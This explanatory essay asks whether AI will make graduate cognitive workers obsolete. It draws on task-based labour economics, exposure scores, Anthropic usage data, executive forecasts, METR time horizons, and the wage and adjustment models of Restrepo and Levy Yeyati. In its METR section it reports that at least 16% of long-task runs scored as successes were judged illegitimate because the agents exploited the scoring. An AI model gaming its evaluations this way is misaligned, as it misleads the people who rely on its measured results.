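# Will AI make cognitive workers obsolete, and can university curricula help them adapt?

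## Tasks, jobs and what it means for a worker to become obsolete

Cognitive work consists mainly of handling information, such as by drafting, coding, analysing or advising. Employers hire university graduates largely to do this work. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people and firms have handed a growing share of it to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text and code. Some of these systems now run for hours without a person stepping in. Researchers disagree about whether cognitive workers will become obsolete as a result, how soon, and whether universities can help them adapt by changing their curricula (their programmes, courses and course content).

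A worker is economically obsolete when their skills no longer earn an acceptable wage because a machine does the same work for less money. This is a narrower condition than AI being able to do part of the job, and most of the economics below concerns the difference between the two. Most of the evidence is American, partly because the standard measures use a US government list of occupations.

### Why economists study tasks

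A job consists of many tasks, and machines rarely take over all of them at once. An accountant reconciles ledgers, chases missing invoices, explains tax bills to clients and signs the accounts. Software that reconciles ledgers perfectly may change how many accountants a firm needs, but it does not do the other three tasks. Labour economists therefore model production as a set of tasks, each assigned to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply.

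*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways that technology changes demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand because automation lowers costs, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. The reinstatement effect raises demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as database administration did once firms had databases.

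Automation can raise or lower overall demand for labour. The worst case for workers is a machine only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces, because it displaces as much labour as a much better machine would but saves almost nothing. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise both labour demand and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital), but there is no guarantee that enough new tasks will appear. When the two economists applied the model to US industry data, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth, all before LLMs, to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement of labour through new tasks, and slower productivity growth. The model also assumes that people keep an advantage at something. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all economically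 valuable work, dispute this.

### An automated task is not a lost job

AI can take over a task, a job can disappear, a skill can lose value, and a person can end up without paid work. Any of these can happen without the others, but arguments about AI and work often treat them as one event.

Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, worked out what would remain of various jobs if people stopped doing the tasks they already use Claude for. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection, so their remaining work would need less skill. Property managers would not see this drop in skill, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiation. This is a thought experiment, since employers can always rearrange the remaining tasks.

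Employers can also reduce jobs by hiring fewer people, without laying anyone off. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviewees were customers talking to their supplier, so their accounts are weak evidence about firms in general. The pattern still matters for graduates, because reduced hiring hurts applicants, who are not included in layoff counts.

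Whether someone then ends up without paid work depends on what other jobs exist and how easily they can move into them. A translator whose rates have fallen by two thirds may be obsolete as a translator, but still be counted as employed in official statistics and be able to earn a good living at something else.

### When every worker becomes twice as productive

Suppose 10,000 contract reviewers each earn $80,000 a year and review 400 contracts, so a review costs $200 and the occupation handles 4 million a year. New software then lets each reviewer do 800. If the software is free, pay does not change, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to clients, the price of a review halves to $100.

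The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2^*e*. Each reviewer now handles twice as many contracts, so the number of reviewers is multiplied by 2^(*e*−1).

| Elasticity of demand | Reviews bought per year | Reviewers needed |
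|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 million | 7,070 |
| 1 | 8 million | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 11.3 million | 14,140 |

The same software, used in the same way by the same people, can add more than 4,000 jobs or cut nearly 3,000. If one reviewer in ten leaves each year anyway, firms can make the whole cut in under four years by not replacing them, and every reviewer who wants to stay keeps a job.

The example's assumptions favor workers. If reviewers' pay makes up only half the price of a review, doubling their output cuts the price by a quarter, and employment then stays level only if the price elasticity of demand is about 2.4. The example also assumes that every review still needs a person. Once the software does the entire review, no reviewers are needed, even if clients buy three times as many reviews.

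### How researchers score exposure to AI

Economists rarely know these elasticities for particular occupations. They do have many estimates of exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or greatly speed up.

The best-known estimates come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which then listed 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether access to an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the tasks into those with no exposure, those that a chatbot alone could speed up that much, and those that it could speed up that much only with extra software built on top of the LLM. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks usually counting double.

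The scores come in three versions. Alpha counts only the tasks for which a chatbot is enough. Beta adds the tasks that need extra software at half weight, and zeta adds them at full weight. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two need only a chatbot and four need extra software, scores 0.2 on alpha, 0.4 on beta and 0.6 on zeta.

On beta, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures are widely quoted, but on the human ratings the share of workers with over half their tasks exposed ranges from 3% to 49%, depending on how one treats software that had not yet been built. Exposure also rises with the preparation a job requires. In occupations that need considerable preparation, typically a bachelor's degree, 34.5% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed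 on beta, compared with 6.1% in occupations that need only a little.

Eloundou and colleagues counted a time saving as exposure whether it helped or replaced the worker, so a high exposure score is compatible with every row of the table above. Exposure also has not closely tracked unemployment so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed.

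The scores also have problems as measurements. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that the 2023 scores describe the models of early 2023 and an American list of jobs, and that they treat work as a set of separable tasks. That leaves out tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, and much of what makes a colleague useful. Eloundou and colleagues themselves acknowledged that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks do not represent most work well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add that the order of tasks matters. AI tends to take over runs of adjacent steps, and firms then bundle the remaining steps into new jobs, so AI can affect two occupations with equal scores quite differently.

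Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed 3.6-fold. Across those models and GPT-4, the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%, according to Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, published by IZA World of Labor. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Yin and colleagues' estimates of the effect on county employment changed from a significant fall to an insignificant rise depending on which scores they used.

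A different rubric can do better. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks and produced average occupational scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Those scores also correlate at about 0.9 with the 2023 beta scores, but the correlation drops to around 0.4 without the tasks that fail a screen for physical work. Much of the agreement therefore reflects the difference between manual and desk work. Exposure scores seem good enough to make that distinction, but a poor basis for telling a student that one graduate occupation is safer than another. Researchers still use the 2023 scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) uses the GPT-4-rated beta as its main measure but notes that it does not record workers completing tasks with AI.

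### What records of AI use add

AI companies have such records, at least for their own customers. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Claude to match a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O\*NET tasks, so that no person had to read them. About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% showed it in at least three quarters.

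Handa and colleagues also sorted conversations by how the person and the AI divided the work. In automation, the AI does the task for the person, either from a single instruction ("translate this document") or with the person only relaying corrections. In complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation, the person works through drafts with the AI, has it check finished work, or learns from it. In that first study, 57% of use was complementary and 43% was automation.

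The split between automation and complementary use has since shifted. Anthropic reported that automation overtook complementary use on Claude's consumer site in August 2025, but that complementary use led again by November, 52% to 45%. Anthropic (2026) found a further small shift towards complementary use in February. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), automation was the main pattern for 97% of tasks among businesses that build Claude into their own software, against 47% on the consumer site. The division of labour also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that people who produced a blog post in its chat products typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while those who used its coding agent typically wrote one prompt. Labels for whole tasks are cruder still, because they record only the larger share. Demirer and colleagues list one task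 that counts as augmentation on a margin of 48.2% to 47.9%.

Refining the categories will not fill the gaps in these records. Anthropic cannot see what users do with the output, and someone who asks Claude about nutrition is probably not a dietitian. Whether a use is classed as automation or as complementary also does not reliably show whether jobs are lost or saved. The contract reviewers used their software in an entirely complementary way, yet with weak demand nearly 3,000 of their jobs still disappeared. An employee may also hand over a whole task and spend the time on something more valuable. Exposure scores and usage studies both start from O\*NET's existing list of tasks, so they cannot register tasks that are not yet on it. They therefore capture almost none of the reinstatement effect, on which much of the optimistic case depends.

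### Why degrees pay, and the race with technology

Economists have two main explanations for why graduates earn more than other workers. In human capital theory, which Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, education teaches skills that make people more productive, and employers pay for the extra output. In signalling theory, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, a degree reveals ability the student already had.

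Spence's argument works even if students learn nothing. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. Earning a degree takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for the able student and 1.5 for the other. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, a degree raises pay by 1, which is worth the effort only for able students. Only they enrol, so employers find that graduates are indeed better workers.

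Most economists think that degrees both build skills and signal ability, but they disagree about the proportions. If human capital explains most of the wage gap, AI that performs what a degree teaches destroys part of the degree's value, and teaching something else could restore it. If signalling explains most of it, new course content does little, and the threat is that AI that does coursework reduces the effort a degree takes. If that effort falls from 1.5 to 0.8 for the weaker student, that student enrols too, and employers can no longer use the degree to distinguish between students.

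Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz applied the human capital view to the whole economy in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). In their account, technology keeps raising demand for educated workers while schools and universities keep raising the supply, and the pay gap between college and high-school graduates depends on which grows faster. In logarithms, the gap equals (*D* − *S*)/σ, where *D* is relative demand for college graduates, *S* is their relative supply, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. Goldin and Katz estimate σ at about 1.6, so a 10% rise in the relative supply of college graduates lowers their relative pay by around 6%. American education expanded fast enough that the gap was smaller in 1980 than in 1915. Then growth in the supply of graduates slowed, and by 2005 the gap had widened enough to reverse most of that decline.

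The usual lesson, to educate more people, depends on *D* continuing to rise, as it did throughout the period Goldin and Katz studied. If AI lowers demand for the tasks that degrees prepare people to do, *D* falls, and training more graduates in the same skills pushes their relative pay down further.

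## The case that AI will make most cognitive labour dispensable

Some forecasters expect demand for graduates to collapse because they think AI will soon do nearly every cognitive task as well as a graduate and for less money. Part of this case concerns how fast AI is improving, and the heads of AI companies have mostly argued that part. The rest concerns what happens to pay once machines can do all the work, which is a question for economic theory. In theory, unlike in these forecasts, workers' share of income can shrink to almost nothing while everyone still has a job.

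### What AI companies have forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He described a possible future in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He expected that in "as little as a couple of years or less" companies would shift from using AI to assist workers to using it to automate their work. A week later, two Anthropic researchers said that white-collar work could be widely automated within a few years (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*).

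Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the more general argument. It calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that will displace less skilled work first and then more skilled work, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. This is the main reason to think history may be a poor guide. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, and displaced workers could learn others. If AI can learn those other skills too, and faster, retraining helps only for a while.

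Amodei's statements have varied since. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a change of narrative. But in June Amodei said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The same month, Anthropic wrote in a policy paper that AI may become "a general substitute for human labor".

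Amodei's autumn statements are closer to the original warning. In a September interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he called the pace of AI progress exponential and said "We need to slow down", though he was talking about AI's risks in general. In late November, Puri's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) reported his warning that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. In December he said that employment risks might limit how fast the US deploys AI, but he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

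Critics say that Amodei is advertising his product, and a company that sells AI does gain when customers believe AI can replace staff. It gains less from proposing a tax on itself, but Amodei did so in the 2025 interview, suggesting that the government take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. In any case, his motives are weak evidence about whether he is right.

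### How the forecasts have fared

Only the early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year range has passed. In June 2026, 13 months after the interview, US unemployment was 4.2%. Lichtenberg reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers, but that hiring of young people was weaker in highly exposed jobs. He forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027.

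The fastest version of Amodei's forecast has therefore failed, and the slowest version runs until May 2030. If the five years in Puri's report start in November 2026, the deadline has moved to late 2031. The unemployment rate is also a poor test of the claim about entry-level jobs, because new graduates are a small part of the workforce.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a nearer-term forecast in January 2025, when he said that Meta and other companies would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" who writes code. Judging this forecast requires a measure of how much engineering an AI can do.

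### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely used measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much sooner.

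GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Zuckerberg's forecast looks somewhat early, though perhaps only by months if it meant self-contained coding tasks. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert cites a later fit with a recent doubling time of 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or roughly a sevenfold increase per year.

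METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough, and as of October 2026 it had published no horizons for several newer models. Extrapolating the trend from Opus 4.6 would give the best agents of December 2026 a horizon of nearly 60 hours, about a week and a half of human work. Reviewers also examined runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring.

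METR compares a 12-hour horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in 12 hours, since its tasks come with complete instructions and need no knowledge of the firm. The figure therefore does not mean that AI can do 12 hours of a professional's job. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

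The strongest reply is that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. If AI can handle office tasks only a fiftieth as long as the software tasks it can handle, it would need about two years to catch up at sevenfold growth a year. This reply works for differences in task length, but it is less convincing for jobs that are hard because they require knowing a client or taking responsibility for a decision, since there is no reason to expect AI to improve at these at the same rate.

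Workplace results are more modest than the test scores. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, infer from field trials and leading firms that AI raises productivity by about 35–57% on the tasks it affects. An estimate based on conversations with Claude puts the gain at roughly fivefold. McCrory also notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any O\*NET occupation. Part of the shortfall comes from slow adoption. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, reported that firms use AI for only a fraction of what it can do.

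### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay if AI eventually became able to do every job. He does not forecast when AGI will arrive. Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu developed the task model described earlier, and Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

In the model, output comes from many kinds of work, and people or computers can do each kind. The amount done of each kind is *L* + *Q*/*α*, where *L* and *Q* are the human labour and computing power used for it, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. If nobody knows how to automate the work, *α* is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He assumes that total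 computing power grows without limit while the number of workers stays fixed.

Restrepo divides work into two types. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing. If the quantity of this work stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

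The first result is that computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If computers produce energy and people do all the science, growth in computing power increases the supply of energy but not of science, and the shortage of science holds back everything else. Moving some computing power into science then raises output more than adding more to energy. The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck left to people alone.

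Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, the principle that two trading partners gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best. The principle does not require both partners to specialise completely. When one is vastly larger, as computers are in his model, it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

### How computing costs set wages

Suppose a unit of computing power adds $2 an hour to output and rents for that price, and that it takes 20 units to match a tax adviser in the most computing-intensive part of her work. No firm will pay her more than $40 an hour, because computers would be cheaper. Competition also keeps her pay from falling below $40, because employing her frees 20 units of computing power that can produce $40 of output an hour elsewhere. If she earned $60 an hour before AGI, when only people could do her work, her pay has fallen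 by a third.

Now suppose the whole economy consists of 100 workers, and replacing each one takes 20 units of computing power, so together they are worth 2,000 units. The table shows what happens as computing power grows.

| Units of computing power | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $8,000 | $40 | 50% |
| 18,000 | $40,000 | $40 | 10% |
| 198,000 | $400,000 | $40 | 1% |

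All 100 people work in every row, for the same wage. The labour share falls because all the growth comes from computers and goes to their owners. As computing power grows without limit, the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo's title refers to this. In his words, "we would not be missed": if half the workers in the bottom row stopped working, output would fall by only half of one per cent.

Workers can still be better off on average than before AGI. If 30 of the 100 workers were tax advisers earning $60 and the other 70 earned $25, the old average was $35.50, so the new wage of $40 is a rise. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below those of an economy without AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive market they must be worth at least as much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them into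 it would raise total output.

The labour share is thus a separate matter from unemployment and destitution. Restrepo's model has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone has work, so it cannot support Amodei's figure of 10–20% unemployment. How well people live also depends on who receives the income from computing, and Restrepo suggests distributing it through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource.

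The guarantee covers total wages, but individual workers can still lose almost all of theirs. If matching a translator takes only a tenth of a unit of computing power, the translator's wage cannot exceed 20 cents an hour. A skill worth that little is obsolete in the sense used here, although Restrepo writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". Work that takes people years to learn may take little computing power, so in this model a long education does not by itself protect a worker's wage.

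Moving into supplementary work does not give workers rising pay either. If hotels keep human receptionists, it is because receptionists earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing power. If their wages rose above that cost, hotels would automate the job.

Restrepo also describes two ways of getting to this point. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only once doing so becomes worthwhile, and wages move gradually. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as someone finds out. A worker whose last remaining task is automated this way takes an immediate pay cut, as the adviser did when her pay fell from $60 to $40.

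### If computing stays scarce or people prefer people

In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, economists Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) accept much of the framework but doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. Annual improvement in processor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have partly made up for this. By their account, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the computing power used to train language models, while hardware efficiency added a 45-fold gain. They expect both kinds of progress to reach limits.

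Scarce computing would protect workers. If a unit of computing rented for $5 instead of $2, replacing the tax adviser would cost $100 an hour, so she would keep her $60. If computing power stopped growing at the level in the table's first row, workers would keep half of all income indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

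Restrepo's figures suggest that the limit his model describes is distant. He estimates that the economy's computers can currently perform about 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18. Even at the lowest estimate, a billion brains perform 10^24, a thousand times the capacity of all the computers. This comparison assumes that replacing a worker takes about as many operations as a human brain performs. Software that needed far fewer would bring the limit much closer, and such software seems likely for many writing and coding tasks.

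People may also insist on human service. Restrepo doubts that this matters much. He asks whether anyone would turn down an AI therapist as good as the best in the world and available at all hours, and he treats any remaining preference for people as something that extra computing power can offset. Thompson and colleagues reply that spectators value the human struggle of athletes, which no amount of computing power can supply.

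They add that AI could still sustain growth without replacing athletes, so this objection doesn't affect the growth result. It does weaken the conclusion about wages, because if no computer can replace a worker, computing costs no longer cap that worker's pay. Restrepo's assumption of constant returns also implies that people buy the same mix of things as they get richer, but in practice they spend a larger share on healthcare, entertainment and education. Suppose people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only humans can provide. If all 100 workers in the example moved into those services, they would earn over $400 an hour in the bottom row, and the labour share would never drop below 10%.

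This would save human labour in general, but not most of what graduates now do. Few clients care whether a person reviews their contract, as long as the review is good. The case that *cognitive* labour will become dispensable is therefore stronger than the case that all labour will. Graduates would have to move to work where customers care whether a person does it.

The claim that workers gain on average has weaknesses. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no computers at all, so, as Thompson and colleagues point out, moving from today's partial automation to full automation could still make workers worse off. Extreme inequality might also let AI's owners change the rules so that workers no longer receive what they contribute. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if land, energy or other resources are scarce, because a zone without AGI would have to compete for them.

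Other models with full automation do not settle whether wages would rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating all production would sharply raise growth and lower the labour share, but that the effect on wages depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) quotes the abstract of a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. The labour share is therefore much more likely to fall than wages are.

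### What Amodei's forecast would require by 2030

Anthropic's economists have built a model that includes unemployment and runs to 2030. Korinek and colleagues use it to compare three scenarios for the United States, without assigning probabilities to them. Cognitive occupations, defined here as management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up about 62% of employment.

In their extreme scenario, AI can help with or take over half of all work tasks, and people use it in 60% of the cases where it could help. Nine tenths of that use is automation, AI more than doubles productivity wherever it is used, and no new tasks appear for people. Unemployment then reaches 11.9% overall and 17.9% among cognitive workers by the start of 2030. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% from its mid-2026 level, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations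 are 34% higher, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

Even these assumptions only bring unemployment to the low end of Amodei's range, and nearly four in five cognitive jobs survive. In the middle scenario, where AI affects 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of the possible cases, unemployment is 4.6% and cognitive employment falls by 3.9%. The model omits advanced robots and the further job losses that would follow if displaced workers cut their spending. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

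Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that Anthropic's economists expect to see some sign of which path the economy is on in the next year or two. In their model, employment outside cognitive work grows in every scenario. Unemployment rises because displaced workers take time to move into those jobs, so the size of the rise depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks.

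## The case that the danger lies in the speed of automation

Some economists worry less about how much work AI will eventually take over than about how many people will lose their jobs at once. If AI automates a third of all work over fifteen years, retirements, retraining and ordinary job changes can absorb much of the loss. If that happens in under five years, displaced workers compete for the same training places and vacancies, and some give up looking for work. This argument does not assume AGI, and people who expect plenty of new jobs in the long run can still accept it.

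*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the argument by holding the eventual amount of automation fixed and changing only how fast it arrives.

### The queue for new work

In the model, AI eventually displaces 35% of the workforce, and a tenth of that displacement has already happened at the start. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and slow again at the end. If *a* is the fraction of the eventual automation that has happened so far, the share of the workforce that loses its work each year is 0.35 × *κ* × *a*(1 − *a*), where *κ* is the speed of adoption. This peaks at 0.35 × *κ*/4, when *a* is one half. Doubling the speed doubles the peak, but the total displaced after the start is still 31.5% of the workforce.

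Displaced workers then need other work, often after retraining. Adjustment capacity is the number of them that training, hiring and placement systems can move into new work each year. Levy Yeyati caps this capacity at *Z* because instructors, course places and career counselling are limited. When *U* people are waiting for new work, the number who find it in a year is *Z* × (1 − e^(−1.26 × *U*/*Z*)). The 1.26 comes from US training records and implies that, with no queue, a worker takes nine or ten months on average to find new work.

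Take a workforce of 100 million and a ceiling of 2.625 million people a year, which is the capacity in Levy Yeyati's reference case.

| People waiting | People who find new work per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.56 million | 11 months |
| 2.5 million | 1.83 million | 16 months |
| 10 million | 2.60 million | 46 months |

With twenty times as many people in the queue, fewer than five times as many find work each year.

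Workers can also leave the labour force permanently, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance. In the model, chances to leave come up at random, and a worker takes one if leaving is worth more to them than continuing to wait. Waiting becomes less attractive when the queue is longer, and when many retrained workers enter the same occupations at once and push down wages there.

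### Finishing in 4.4 years instead of 14.6

Levy Yeyati mainly compares a speed of *κ* = 0.3 with *κ* = 1. The durations below are the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption, which is ln(81)/*κ* years. The numbers of people again assume a workforce of 100 million.

| | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced in total | 31.5 million | 31.5 million |
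| Workers displaced per year at the peak | 2.6 million | 8.75 million |
| Share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Workers who leave for good | 2.5 million | 8.2 million |

In the slow transition, displacement at its peak just reaches the system's capacity to place workers. In the fast one, it exceeds that capacity for the first 4.6 years. During that time, 28.6 million people lose their work and the system can place at most 12.1 million, so at least 16.5 million are still waiting or have given up.

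Fast adoption also brings the economy's productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the eventual gain in labour productivity must be to outweigh the extra harm. If only market output counts, the required gain is 12.0%, of which 8.1 points are due to people leaving the labour force and 3.8 to time spent retraining and waiting. If time outside work also has value, which he puts at 58% of the lost earnings, the required gain falls to 7.2%.

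He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain: 1.4%, based on the hours workers report saving, and 4.1% and 9.4% from the OECD. Only the highest exceeds the 7.2% threshold, and none reaches 12.0%. AI as capable as Amodei expects would presumably raise productivity by much more. But it would also take over more of the work, and the 7.2% threshold rises to 9.9% if AI eventually displaces 45% of workers instead of 35%. A gain above either threshold would not mean that displaced workers were better off, since the calculation gives their losses no more weight than anyone else's gains.

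### How each displaced worker slows the others

A worker who joins a crowded queue makes everyone else in it wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that at the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker causes losses worth 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker loses 1.22 years of this, and other people in the queue lose the remaining 1.29. Economists call the loss to others an externality, a cost that the person or firm causing it does not pay. Five years after the peak, the externality has shrunk to 0.46 years. Doubling capacity would cut its peak to 0.31, and halving capacity would raise it to 1.85.

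Firms therefore have an incentive to automate too early. Levy Yeyati uses average earnings of about $74,000 a year. On his figures, replacing a worker five years after the peak rather than at it would save workers about $95,000 in total. But a firm that would gain $40,000 by not waiting will still automate at the peak, because it pays none of the workers' losses.

### Which results depend on assumptions

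Some of these results follow from the form of the equations. Faster adoption along an S-shaped curve always raises the peak without changing the total. A longer queue always slows placement for each person in it when capacity has a ceiling. If the system could place workers in proportion to the length of the queue, the externality would disappear. The case therefore depends on the ceiling, whose shape Levy Yeyati assumes rather than estimates, though another common formula for it barely changes the 7.2% threshold.

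The sizes of these effects depend on the model's calibration. The 8.0% who leave in the slow transition is an input, because Levy Yeyati set workers' behaviour to match a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans. The 26.0% who leave in the fast transition is a result, but it depends on capacity, which he set equal to peak displacement in the slow transition. With half that capacity, 24.4% leave in the slow transition and 45.3% in the fast one. The threshold rises from 3.4% with twice the reference capacity to 9.0% with half, then falls to 7.6% with a sixth, because when capacity is very scarce many people leave even if adoption is slow.

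Nobody has measured this capacity, but recent job losses give a sense of scale. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million Americans who lost jobs in 2023–25 because their employer closed, moved, cut their position or had too little work. That is about 2.5 million a year, or 1.5% of a labour force of roughly 170 million. In January 2026, 67.6% of these displaced workers had jobs again.

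Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, thinks the market could absorb the workers AI displaces. The US creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million, the Miami Herald reported, and he calculates that 5% more job creation would be enough. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade, which is roughly the number of workers Goldman expects AI to displace in that time. In Levy Yeyati's fast transition, about 15 million Americans would lose their jobs in the peak year alone. Briggs and Levy Yeyati can both be right, because they assume firms adopt AI at different speeds. New jobs may also come too late, since *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation.

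### Why workers move slowly between occupations

People move most easily into jobs that use skills they already have, and AI is likely to affect those jobs too. A bookkeeper could quickly learn payroll work, but software can also do that work. To measure this overlap, Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, compared occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they need. He then had GPT-4o judge which of 19,200 tasks AI could do. It selected about a third, and those tasks cluster in occupations with similar skill requirements.

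Fan estimates that in the short run, a 10% rise in relative pay in one group of occupations increases relative moves into it by less than 1%. Over decades, people move much more. Robots and conventional software have spread gradually since 1985, and he estimates that changes in which occupations people work in absorbed about two thirds of the resulting shift in demand. The rest lowered relative pay in exposed occupations. Workers recovered about half of their wage losses by changing occupation.

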